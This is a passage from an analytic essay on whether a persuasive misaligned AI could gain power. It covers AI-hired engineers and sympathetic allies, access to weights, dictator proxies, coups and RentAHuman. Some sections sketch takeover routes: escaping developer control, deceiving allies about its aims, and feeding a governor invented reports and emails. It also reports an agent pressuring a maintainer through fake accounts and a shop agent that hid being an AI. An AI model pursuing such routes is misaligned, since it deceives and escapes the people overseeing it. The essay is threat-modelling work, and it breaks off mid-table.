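Smaller companies spend much less. Over roughly a year, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million on computing power for research, and its rival Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 23 and 12 percent of those budgets, or about $32 million and $27 million respectively. One successful call-center fraud could have paid for either company's final runs, though not for the experiments behind them. But both companies are behind the leaders, so an AI that was already a leading model would gain little by paying for a weaker one.

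Almost no fraud could raise enough money to build a large data center. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion before it opens. All the Internet crime losses reported to the FBI in 2025 would cover just over half of that. The $4 billion from the OneCoin fraud might cover about a tenth.

### Scarce chips and visible buildings

Having the money for computing power doesn't guarantee that a supplier will sell it. *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in spring 2026 by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, compared renting a cluster of chips to "trying to buy drugs". Epoch AI estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply it grew 3.4-fold. Suppliers with a waiting list can favor customers they already know. A new company with a lot of cash but no history or product would be at the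 back of the line, and its bank might ask where the cash came from.

A human proxy with a real identity can pass an ordinary customer check, so such checks would probably not stop an AI from renting small amounts of computing power. Large rentals usually involve negotiation, and the proxy would have to explain what the computers were for. An extraordinarily persuasive AI could help with the explanation, but it would still have to compete with customers who can pay as much and prove who they are.

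Some determined buyers get around official bans on chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, which would be 100,000 chips if each cost $30,000. The smugglers needed companies, shippers and customers who wanted the chips.

Building a data center is much harder to hide than renting part of one. Companies now build leading models in huge data centers. In 2014 a participant in Grace's reading group had worried that, unlike nuclear weapons, superintelligent AI could be developed without "huge conspicuous infrastructure," by a group of researchers with some computers in a basement. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest site it tracks, in New Carlisle, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses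 about 800 on average. Epoch finds such sites with satellite images and building permits, and can estimate their power from the cooling equipment.

Sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find, and OneCoin's money would have built one of roughly that size. Finding a data center also doesn't reveal who is using it, because many customers can share one. An AI that rented a few racks in a large data center would be invisible from above. An AI that could raise money by talking could therefore most clearly afford small rentals, but their main weakness is that they add little computing power.

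### What one engineer can supply

A persuaded engineer could be more useful to the AI than money. She might register a company, rent and maintain servers, repair software or introduce the AI to colleagues. If she worked for the AI's developer, she might also have access to its weights, which money can't buy. Her help alone could then determine whether the AI can exist outside its developer's control. This is a good reason for developers to require a second person's approval for such access.

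A researcher could also tell the AI which ideas had failed, which might save it hundreds of millions of dollars. Denain and Wu point out that if most research spending goes on finding out what works, someone who already knows what works can get similar results for a fraction of the cost. This is the best case for persuasion replacing money, but the evidence is mixed. Companies that learn from the leaders should be able to spend a larger share of their budget on final training runs. MiniMax did this, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Companies can also learn from a competitor without an insider's help. Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to learn from them.

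One engineer can't replace a laboratory. An earlier Epoch AI study found that staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing leading models, which suggests that building them takes a lot of skilled work as well as computing power. No single researcher knows how to do all of that work. Some of it requires tacit knowledge, meaning skill people gain by practice and can't fully write down, such as sensing from small signs that a long training run is going wrong. Aum's biologist lacked that kind of skill with bacteria. Someone who has it may still be unable to use it without her usual colleagues and equipment.

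The shortage of chips makes it harder for her to use her employer's equipment in secret. She might get away with a small overnight job, but a training run that needed thousands of chips for weeks would take them from colleagues who were waiting to use them, and those colleagues would ask where the chips had gone.

### People who think an AI deserves freedom

An AI could hire an engineer through an invented company for what looked like an ordinary job. If she didn't know she was working for an AI, she would have no reason to feel guilty or report it. But she would expect a salary, and she would expect the company to have a product and customers, so the AI would have to keep its story consistent for as long as it needed her.

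A sincere ally knows she is helping an AI and thinks it is right to help. She may believe that the AI can suffer, that its developer has no right to delete it, or that it would govern better than people do. Such views aren't hard to find. One objection Karnofsky often hears to his warnings is that it might be fine, or even good, if AIs defeated us, because "they have rights too". He replies that AIs may well deserve rights, but that he would expect AIs capable of defeating us entirely to run the world for their own goals rather than compromise.

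Allies of this kind could be more useful than people the AI has deceived about its identity. They might work unpaid, take risks, and stay loyal after learning things that would make an employee quit. They could also plan ahead, since they know what the work is for. The AI could also make them promises, as Karnofsky imagines when he describes AIs telling people that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat those who helped them better.

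But people who act on principle also have their own ideas about what to do. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He spoke to the press, published conversations with it and said he had found it a lawyer. Google fired him. He was a skilled insider who sincerely sympathized with an AI, and he campaigned in public, much as GPT-4o's supporters did later. His campaign drew a lot of attention to LaMDA but did not free it. A misaligned AI would need an ally willing to act in secret, and even an ally who believed in the AI's rights might refuse to harm other people for it. The AI would therefore have to deceive that ally about its final aims, even if it told the truth about what it was.

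### The XZ Utils affair

Winning a technical community's trust can take years. The best-documented example is an attack on XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A volunteer named Lasse Collin had maintained the project largely alone for many years.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in improvements, and over the next two years did a great deal of useful work. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share responsibility. Collin had said that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and he eventually made Jia Tan a fellow maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a hidden backdoor that could have given its creators access to a very large number of computers.

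The attackers seem to have gained Collin's trust entirely in writing, without paying him, threatening him with exposure or meeting him in person, so an AI could in principle have done the same. They were also patient, unlike the AI agent that pressured a maintainer through new fake accounts in July 2026 without success.

But the XZ attackers needed much more than persuasion. Jia Tan earned trust by contributing working code for months, and the backdoor was so sophisticated that many security experts suspected a government. Someone who was persuasive but couldn't program could not have made those contributions or built the backdoor. Today's leading models can write useful code, so an AI would probably have the skill to make the early contributions. Programming is a separate ability from persuasion, though, so the XZ affair is evidence of what the two can do together.

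Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor in March 2024, before it had reached most stable versions of Linux. While testing database software, he noticed that logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than it should and used too much processing power, and he investigated until he found the cause. Freund had no role in XZ Utils, so the attackers had had no reason to win him over. An AI that hides something in a technical system has the same problem, because it can work on the people it knows about, but a stranger may still notice the effects.

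The attackers came close, and an equally patient campaign could have succeeded elsewhere without anyone finding out.

### Directing experts without being one

Suppose an AI has money, rented servers and a dozen loyal specialists, but understands no more about their fields than an ordinary educated person. It still has to choose the right specialists, decide what they should work on and judge whether the work is any good.

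People without expertise often manage experts. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, without being a physicist. He chose Robert Oppenheimer to direct the scientific work at Los Alamos and relied heavily on his judgment. But Groves had the American government's money and authority, and many of the world's best physicists already wanted the project to succeed. He could also set several teams to work on the same problem by different methods, which an AI with a dozen secret helpers could seldom do.

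How well an outsider can check an expert's work depends on the task. Anyone can see whether a server is running or whether a new program beats the old one at chess. It is much harder to tell whether a research idea that has failed for six months is nearly working or hopeless. If the helpers tried to improve the AI itself, the AI could measure whether the new version scored better on tests, but it might not be able to tell whether the new version still had the same goals. The AI would therefore be taking a serious risk if it let people retrain it when it couldn't supervise them.

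Asking more experts helps with some questions. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each expert independently has a 70 percent chance of being right. A majority of nine experts would be right 90 percent of the time. But on an unsolved problem, most experts may be wrong. If each has only a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of nine would be right 27 percent of the time, which is worse than asking one expert. Each additional expert might also report the AI.

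Great persuasive skill could even make the AI's judgment worse. It needs its experts to tell it when a plan won't work, but it might convince a doubtful engineer that a flawed plan is sound. The policy experiments showed that AI can be very convincing with inaccurate claims. Fear and devotion gave Asahara's followers reasons not to contradict him, but an AI could lose its experts' honest advice by being too good at winning arguments. It could avoid this by asking neutral questions and hiding its own opinion, if it knew which questions to ask.

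The AI could also consult other AI systems, which are cheap and wouldn't need to believe in its cause, but they can't yet fully replace skilled staff. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Better models could narrow the gap, but the AI would then be getting its technical knowledge from a machine, and would need only money or access to do so.

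## How persuasion could become political power

An AI could try to gain political power by helping a supporter rise to the top of a government, or by influencing someone who is already there. That leader could protect the AI's servers, call off investigations and order companies to build more servers, whereas an engineer who secretly runs the servers can do so only until the authorities find out.

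### Could an AI make a dictator?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could gain power by backing a person who is still rising in politics. Lenin and Hitler spent years on the political fringe and rose largely by getting other people to follow them. On this argument, an AI more persuasive than they were could do the same through a human proxy, who would give the speeches and hold the office.

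According to the essay, dictators had enough control for an AI's purposes, since they could order their subjects to build infrastructure and weapons, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. This is a response to some people's objection that even dictators never had full control, because they had to work within a system of other powerful people. AI surveillance could also help future dictators check that their subordinates are obeying.

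Luck is harder to dismiss as an explanation, since Lenin and Hitler may simply have lived at times that suited them, which nobody can plan for. Against this, the essay argues that conscious ambition on this scale is rare in the population but much more common among dictators, and that both men wrote about their plans years before carrying them out.

Ambition clearly helps, but an ambitious person's chance of becoming a dictator can still be very small. Suppose one adult in 100 million becomes a dictator, one in 10,000 has this kind of ambition, and every dictator has it. An adult with this ambition is then 10,000 times more likely than the average adult to become a dictator, but the chance is still only one in 10,000.

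The essay's solution is that an AI could back many proxies and give more help to those who make progress. If it backed 200 ambitious people with the odds above, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 2 percent. If its help made each of them 100 times more likely to succeed, that chance would be 87 percent. The argument therefore depends on how much a persuader's help raises a person's odds, and the careers of Lenin and Hitler provide some evidence about that.

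### How the Bolsheviks won over a garrison

In early 1917 a revolution overthrew Russia's tsar. A Provisional Government took over, but it had to share power with the Petrograd Soviet, an elected council of workers and soldiers in the capital. Lenin, who led a radical socialist party called the Bolsheviks, was in exile in Switzerland. According to the textbook chapter *Lenin and the Bolshevik Revolution*, Germany gave him safe passage home because it hoped he would undermine Russia's war effort.

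Historians disagree about how the Bolsheviks took power in autumn 1917. Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017) contrasts the Soviet view that the takeover was a popular uprising led by a disciplined party with the common Western view that it was a coup by a small conspiracy with little public support. The historian Alexander Rabinowitch rejects much of both views. Smith's *Year One in Petrograd* credits him with showing that war-weary workers and soldiers supported the takeover.

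Rabinowitch's *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power* describes how the Bolsheviks won over the soldiers stationed in and around the capital, who numbered more than 200,000 in early 1917. The Bolsheviks put more effort into the garrison than any other party. They set up party cells inside regiments, opened a soldiers' club and held rallies that drew thousands. Their newspaper for soldiers had a circulation of 50,000, and the troops wrote many of its articles.

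The message succeeded largely because the soldiers already wanted what it promised. They feared being sent to the front, and the Bolsheviks were the only major party that had not supported the war. Even so, an armed uprising in July failed. Some regiments ignored the party's appeals, and others turned against it after the government released supposed evidence that Lenin was a German agent.

The party recovered partly because of its opponents' mistakes. In August the army's commander, General Kornilov, tried to set up a military dictatorship. To defend itself, the government freed imprisoned Bolsheviks and let their supporters have weapons. In October it tried to move much of the garrison to the front, which convinced the soldiers that it meant to crush the revolution.

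Lenin had trouble persuading even his own colleagues. When he wrote from hiding in September to demand an immediate seizure of power, the party's Central Committee considered burning his letters and voted to keep one copy of each. He reportedly admitted later that acting then could have been a disaster. In mid-October, only 8 of 19 district representatives thought people in their areas were ready to fight. One organizer said many would act if the Soviet asked them to, but few would for the party.

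The Bolsheviks therefore worked through a committee of the Petrograd Soviet, which they now controlled, and presented each step as self-defense. Nearly the whole garrison agreed to ignore any order the committee had not approved. Rabinowitch thinks this largely decided the outcome, because it left the government with almost no troops. He doubts the Bolsheviks would have won against even a few disciplined units.

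According to *The Age of World War*, the Bolsheviks had the support of only about a quarter of Russians, against 40 percent for the largest rival party, but they were strongest in the cities where the struggle took place. An AI's proxy may not need to persuade a whole country if it can win over the armed people near the government. But the Bolsheviks did so while Russia was losing a war and after the old police force had collapsed. An AI that sent the same messages to well-paid soldiers in peacetime would have much less discontent and disorder to exploit.

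### What Hitler's speeches did

Hitler seems a better example of the power of speech. He gave 455 public speeches between March 1927 and March 1933, to a total audience of at least 4.5 million. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to over 37 percent in July 1932. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, compared places Hitler visited with similar places he did not, to find out how much the speeches contributed.

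Hitler's speeches made almost no measurable difference in parliamentary elections. Most of the estimated effects on voting were within one percentage point of zero. The exception was the second round of the 1932 presidential election, when the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself. Hitler flew around the country to make 21 appearances, which seem to have won him some votes, although he lost.

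This comparison can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere, such as admiration for Hitler among people who only read about him. Selb and Munzert think such effects were limited, because the Nazis had little access to the national media and most coverage was hostile. They also measured only Hitler's visits, not the whole party's work. They cite an earlier study in which the Nazis gained more votes in communities where the local party held events, so organization may have mattered more than Hitler's appearances.

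By the end of 1932 Hitler was losing ground. The Nazis had lost two million votes and 34 seats in the November election, they were short of money, and the depression that had helped them was starting to lift. The historian Henry Ashby Turner's account of the following weeks, which The New York Review of Books summarizes, stresses luck and the mistakes of a few politicians.

One of them was Franz von Papen, a former chancellor who wanted revenge on his successor, Kurt von Schleicher. Papen met Hitler on January 4, 1933, and then lobbied President Hindenburg, who appointed the chancellor. He misled Hindenburg about Hitler's demands and let him believe that Hitler would govern through parliament. Hindenburg disliked Hitler but was very fond of Papen, and he made Hitler chancellor on January 30.

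*Why Was Hitler Appointed Chancellor?* (The Sunday Posts, 2017) quotes the historian Ian Kershaw, who considers Hitler's own actions "of only secondary importance in bringing him to power". Other historians give more weight to long-term causes, and Beck and Jones describe a lasting debate over whether the appointment was an accident or the inevitable result of those causes. But Hitler also brought millions of voters and a private army of storm troopers to the bargain, and without them Papen would have had little reason to seek him out.

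These two careers weaken the claim that dictators gain power through persuasion alone. Persuasion gave both men an organized following, but they could not take power with it until a crisis or a bargain gave them an opening. Hitler became chancellor after Franz von Papen, not Hitler himself, persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. His appointment is better evidence for influencing people who already hold office than for backing a gifted speaker.

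### Keeping control of a proxy

Papen's example also shows the risk of trying to rule through someone else. He boasted that within two months he and his allies would have Hitler cornered so tightly "that he'll squeal". According to DW's *1933*, conservative politicians thought they could use Hitler as a tool. But once he was chancellor, with his own party and storm troopers, he no longer needed them.

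Germany did better with Lenin because it only needed him to disrupt Russia's war effort, which he would have done anyway, and did not need his obedience afterward. An AI that wanted lasting control would be in Papen's position, because once its proxy commanded the police and the army, the proxy could switch the AI off or replace it with a more obedient model.

The AI might keep its influence over the proxy by being useful, or by threatening to reveal how the proxy came to power. Usefulness seems safer for the AI, since a dictator would have a strong reason to destroy a blackmailer. But the AI would have to remain more useful than any other AI the dictator could consult.

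### An efficient market for power

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is one side of an argument with a friend, who held that "there is mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, easy profits disappear because traders rush to take them. If power works the same way, someone has probably already tried any easy route to it, and rivals will try to block anyone who starts to gain it. People also react to strange events they can't explain, whereas a software flaw stays open until someone fixes it.

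Lenin and Hitler both met this kind of resistance. Bavaria banned Hitler from public speaking for two years, and many other German states followed. In the 1932 presidential election, two large parties supported Hindenburg to keep Hitler out. Russia's government arrested many Bolsheviks in July 1917 and began to break up the regiments that had joined the uprising.

But the resistance weakened when the danger seemed to have passed. Bavaria lifted its ban after the Nazis' poor election results made them seem harmless. The Russian government never put the arrested Bolsheviks on trial. The essay accepts that something like an efficient market exists, but argues that it has often failed against political geniuses in times of crisis.

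An AI could take advantage of these lapses by waiting. Lenin failed for years before he got an opportunity during the war, and according to the essay, AI is likely to produce crises of its own, for example through mass unemployment. But developers often replace a model within a year or two, so an AI could wait for years only if it escaped its developer or could pass its goals on to its successors. Waiting would also give its rivals time to build better AI.

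Using many proxies would also raise the risk of exposure. If each of 200 proxies had a one in 50 chance of exposing the plan, exposure would be 98 percent likely. With a chance of one in 1,000 each, it would be 18 percent likely. The safest proxies for the AI would be politicians who didn't know about the plan and thought they were using an ordinary assistant. Opponents would then see 200 seemingly unconnected careers and might not notice a plan to resist. But politicians who didn't know they were serving an AI would be free to ignore its advice.

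If everyone had equally persuasive AI, much of the advantage might disappear. One commenter on the essay expects that more people would then compete for power and power would be spread more evenly. Selb and Munzert's results fit this view, since Hitler's speeches had a clear effect only when his main opponent was not campaigning. A study they cite reports that both the Nazis and their opponents handed out leaflets in Bavaria before Hitler's visits during the two parliamentary elections later in 1932.

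This balance might not form if opposing politicians used the same misaligned AI, or different AIs that cooperated, or if one side controlled the means of communication. According to research that Selb and Munzert cite, areas with better radio reception supported the Nazis less before 1933, when most broadcasts favored the government. Those areas became more supportive soon after the Nazis took over the media, so controlling the stations mattered more there than having a gifted speaker.

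### Advising people who already have power

An AI that advised a president or prime minister could gain influence gradually by giving good advice, without needing to build a movement. For example, a governor might ignore her AI assistant's warning about a problem with an infrastructure bill, then start listening to its advice after the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs and her popularity falls.

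Months later the AI tells her a longtime adviser is secretly working against her. Her chief of staff has noticed the adviser is often away. She reads a think tank report criticizing his past recommendations and angry emails from voters demanding action on an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks for evidence in his favor, the AI shows her only the weakest arguments. The AI invented the report, wrote many of the emails and chose which others she saw, so her reasons to distrust the adviser are less independent than they seem.

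The AI relies on its record and its control over what the governor reads, so it never needs a brilliant argument. She can't easily stop using it, because if she checks everything herself, she will make decisions more slowly than rivals who trust their assistants. The lie is also believable, since advisers do sometimes betray their employers. It would be much harder to convince her of something absurd.

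Skeptics point out that politicians have always relied on advisers with biases and private aims. For example, military and scientific experts tend to exaggerate the threats in their own fields, and leaders sometimes trust them too much or too little. This leads to bad decisions, but the experts rarely end up running the country, because leaders hear from competing advisers and do most of the final thinking themselves.

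An AI could weaken both of these protections. The same AI could advise a leader, the leader's staff and the people who are supposed to check their work, like a company assistant that every approver consults. It could also summarize the reports of every competing adviser. The danger would be greatest if events moved too fast for officials to follow the reasoning, so that they had to accept or reject the AI's advice as a whole.

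Skeptics also say, correctly, that this is deference to competence rather than persuasion. The distinction matters for an AI whose only great strength is talking. Such an AI could flatter the governor and explain its views well, but it would have missed the problem with the infrastructure bill as often as an ordinary aide, so it would have trouble building the track record that the rest of the story depends on.

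The people who run AI companies could be targets too. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests they may be unusually easy to win over, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and are biased in favor of things they helped to create. An AI that controlled such a company could hide spyware in the code the company's models write for customers, and reach everyone who used its chatbot. But the people running these companies also know more than most about how AI can deceive, and have the means to test it. Persuading a chief executive would not automatically get the AI past the company's engineers and security staff.

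An AI might also ask leaders for less than command of a state. Another commenter on the essay thinks a persuasive AI would first convince everyone that the problem of AI safety had been solved. Officials would then remove restrictions without thinking they were giving up any power.

### How officials use AI now

Some of the world's most powerful people already ask chatbots about their work. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Time report that Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company, with Musk in the room. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, people celebrated in the streets, and officials said he came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

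The episode shows how quickly one correct prediction can impress a leader, but it doesn't show that Grok influenced the decision. Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats, and he may have made up his mind before he asked. Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions to them as if they were objective analysis. That could cause terrible decisions, but a misaligned AI that only agreed with a leader would not be steering him. To gain power, it would have to change his mind when it mattered and still keep his trust.

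Other known uses are more routine. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, reports that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his side of a political dispute. His office said he had used it to check legal facts, not to make government decisions. The US senator Tommy Tuberville says he asks ChatGPT about subjects such as Medicare. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) reports that an aide asked ChatGPT for feedback on a speech for Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, though the government said it did not use the suggestions.

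Such reports show that officials consult AI, but not how often its answers change what they do. They also show political rivals reacting, much as the market view predicts. Opposition politicians criticized Lee, and Democratic lawmakers in the United States questioned Trump's reported reliance on a privately controlled chatbot and warned that its answers could be wrong or manipulated (AFP, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?*, 2026).

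But rivals can only react to what they know about. When reporters asked Trump how he uses AI, he replied, "I don't want to tell you that." In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that there is no simple way to monitor whether a leader is using AI well, and that the more powerful a person is, the more they need people around them who can hold them to account. She adds that someone has to spend time checking the sources a chatbot gives, because its answer may not have been based on them.

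### What a coup needs besides a leader

Even if an AI completely won over a general, a president or the head of an AI company, that person would still need many others to cooperate before taking control of a country. Tom Davidson, who researches how people might use AI to seize power, describes three kinds of coup in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

| Kind of coup | What the persuaded leader has | What the leader still needs |
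|---|---|---|
| Military | Authority over some troops | Other units that believe the coup has succeeded |
| Executive | A high office and its legal powers | Loyal judges, legislators and officials, and an army that doesn't intervene |
| Corporate | The most capable AI | Control of armed force, and secrecy until then |

The success of a military coup depends heavily on what soldiers expect one another to do. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that few soldiers want to fight their own countrymen, so most will join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. They capture radio stations, announce that the army supports them and occupy important buildings. Some gather the top commanders and declare that everyone present has already agreed. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support the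 coup.

Davidson thinks that a tenth of an army could be enough to carry out a coup if the rest did nothing, even if most of the others privately supported the old government. Persuasion would help, and an AI could produce convincing broadcasts or fake messages from commanders. But the plotters' claims are believable partly because soldiers can see troops in the streets. A single real general could undo a fake announcement by denying it in public, so the AI would still need some armed people to act first.

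The plotters must also be able to govern afterward. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one because so many people disliked its rule and stopped cooperating.

An executive coup is slower. An elected leader fills the courts and legislature with loyalists and removes limits on the office one at a time. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Throughout, the leader needs a large coalition and a justification its members can accept. Davidson expects that US soldiers' loyalty to the Constitution would make it very hard to get the army's help. Replacing soldiers with machines could remove that obstacle, but someone would have to build the machines first.

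The head of an AI company would begin with the best AI but no troops. They could train the company's models to be secretly loyal to them, then wait for the armed forces to adopt the models. Davidson considers this technically difficult, partly because a new test could reveal the loyalty years later if anyone had kept a copy of the model. The armed forces would also use many specialized systems and check them for hidden flaws.

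Opponents with their own AI might not be able to stop a coup. Its leader could deny them access to the most capable models. Even with equally good AI, they would lack the leader's authority over government systems. Their AI could recommend that a military drone disobey the president, but it couldn't install new software on the drone.

Davidson also distinguishes persuasion from strategic planning, which he expects AI to develop later. Models learn from huge numbers of conversations, but they get little direct feedback on which long political plans succeed. An AI that could recruit a general might therefore not know when he should act, which buildings to take or whom to tell.

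The most promising partner for a misaligned AI may be a leader who already wants to seize power. The AI would only have to convince him that it was loyal. A president who believed this might put it in charge of military systems for his own coup. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that this would make it easy for the AI to take power for itself, because the president couldn't easily use humans to control it during the coup. But he would choose the AI for its ability to plan operations and operate weapons, which an AI that could only persuade would lack.

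## What persuaded people would have to supply in force and industry

To dominate the world, an AI would have to overcome armed opposition and keep its computers powered, repaired and eventually replaced, all of which takes people today. An AI that has won over a president can get him to order a power station to stay open, but the station runs only if its engineers turn up for work.

### The work behind a running computer

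Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluator METR, has described the physical work AI systems would have to take over to survive without humans. The table adds transport and armed protection to her list. The times are rough guesses.

| What the AI needs | Who supplies it now | When a stoppage would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power station and grid workers | Within hours or days |
| Repairs and cooling | Data center technicians, builders | Within weeks |
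| Transport | Drivers, ship crews, port workers | Within days for fuel, later for parts |
| New chips | Chip factory staff and the makers of their machines | Within years, as old chips fail |
| Raw materials | Miners, including those who dig very pure quartz for chips | When stocks run out |
| Protection | Soldiers, police, guards | As soon as someone attacks |

An AI trying only to survive for a few years could manage without new chips. It might run more copies of itself on existing chips by making its code more efficient, though Cotra expects such improvements to run out eventually.

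Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. Even ten million would be a thousand times the number of followers Aum had in Japan, which was about 10,000. But most of these people would not need persuading. A miner in Chile works for wages and doesn't care which AI will run on the chips their work helps produce. An AI that left the economy alone would benefit from this labor just as AI companies do now.

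Once the AI openly opposed governments, they could cut off its electricity, ban sales to it or bomb its data centers. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, argues that hostile AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories and build drones or other military equipment. Governments might hesitate to attack a strong enough headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. But the AIs Karnofsky describes can also design weapons, operate robots and break into computer systems. An AI that could only persuade would have to find people to do each of these jobs.

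### Errands, followers and armies

The people an AI directs could be hired workers, believers or state employees, and these groups differ greatly in what they can provide.

| Kind of help | What it could supply | What keeps people working | What the AI would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired errands | Deliveries, inspections, simple repairs | Payment for each task | Armed force and access to guarded sites |
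| Willing followers | Risky or secret work, and whatever access they already have | Belief in the AI or its cause | Heavy weapons and large-scale industry |
| Command of a state's forces | An army, police, and power over industry | Pay, law and fear of punishment | The forces and factories of other states |

Someone who will photograph a shop for $25 is unlikely to attack an army base for any sum the AI could offer. The AI's followers might try, but the cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited at most about 100 current or former soldiers. Only a state already has enough trained soldiers and weapons to fight another state.

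Controlling one state would not by itself give the AI decisive power. The state's leader couldn't order a chip factory in Taiwan to keep supplying the AI, and other countries would still have armies. If the state had nuclear weapons, they might protect the AI from invasion, but they would not give it control of other countries.

### What AI agents have hired people to do

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people to do tasks in the physical world. It now advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles. Early requests included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour, according to Semafor. An agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer after detecting that supplies were low.

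However, much of the demand seems to come from humans. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings from February and traced about a third to software connections rather than the ordinary website. The median price was $25 per worker. Only 37 listings were marked "completed", and requesters could mark them that way whether or not anyone had done the work. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 779 tasks advertised by late May, all but one on RentAHuman. Nearly half involved physical action, but only 72 were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, and those 72 came from 20 account names.

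Neither study could establish whether a person was supervising a given agent. An agent on the site usually works for the company or developer that connected it, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The number of registered workers also doesn't show how much work gets done. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

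An agent that hires strangers can't watch them work. About 37 percent of the tasks YeckehZaare examined required a photograph as proof, and 31 percent required proof of the worker's identity. An AI could check a delivery this way, but it could learn little from a photograph about whether someone had repaired a generator properly.

Small payments to many people are also expensive. Paying ten million people $25 a day would cost $250 million a day, so the $4 billion that OneCoin took in would last 16 days.

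Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, has had more responsibility. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how the safety startup Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired staff after phone interviews. To avoid putting off good candidates, it did not always tell applicants it was an AI.

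*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported Luna's first dismissal of a worker in August 2026. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy until Andon Labs told it to search its memory. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

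The shop also shows what can happen when people depend on an AI's instructions. Two customers visited in June while Luna was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorized it.

Andon Labs runs a similar café in Stockholm, where an AI called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes a "Hall of Shame" shelf that the staff started for Mona's odd purchases. Helpers can also manipulate the AI they work with. Anthropic reports that in 2025 its employees talked an AI shopkeeper in their office into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

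These agents got people to do real work, but they had money to spend, and in the best-documented cases a company supported them and could intervene. None of these people had to fight, break the law or stay loyal after learning that the AI opposed humanity.

### Why persuaded supporters may not stay

Supporters can change their minds, quarrel, fall ill or die, and rivals can win them over, perhaps with equally persuasive AI. In the policy experiments, most of the effect of a single conversation faded within a year, so an AI that held power through persuasion would have to keep persuading its supporters.

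Suppose an AI has 1,000 helpers, and each has a 2 percent chance of leaving in any month. If it recruits nobody, it will have about 785 after a year and 298 after five years. New recruits could replace those who leave. But if 20 particular helpers are irreplaceable, perhaps because they control the power supply or the weapons, the chance that all 20 are still there after a year is less than 1 percent.

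An upgrade could also divide the AI's supporters. Many people who were attached to GPT-4o rejected GPT-5 as a replacement, and supporters of a more powerful AI might likewise disagree about which version to follow.

Human rulers face the same problem and don't solve it by persuasion alone. They pay soldiers and officials, which gives even those who dislike the government a reason to come to work. Laws attach authority to an office, so when a general dies, the troops obey the next one. Force makes it dangerous for anyone to refuse alone. A dictator can therefore stay in power when few people still believe in him, as long as those who want to remove him can't act together.

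An AI that gained control of a state could use the same methods. It would have some advantages over a human ruler, since it wouldn't grow old and could talk to every important supporter every day. But its technicians might retrain or replace it, whereas a dictator's staff can't directly edit his mind.

### When could AI manage without people?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient if they have enough robots, factories, mines and power stations to keep increasing their own numbers even if every human died.

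| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
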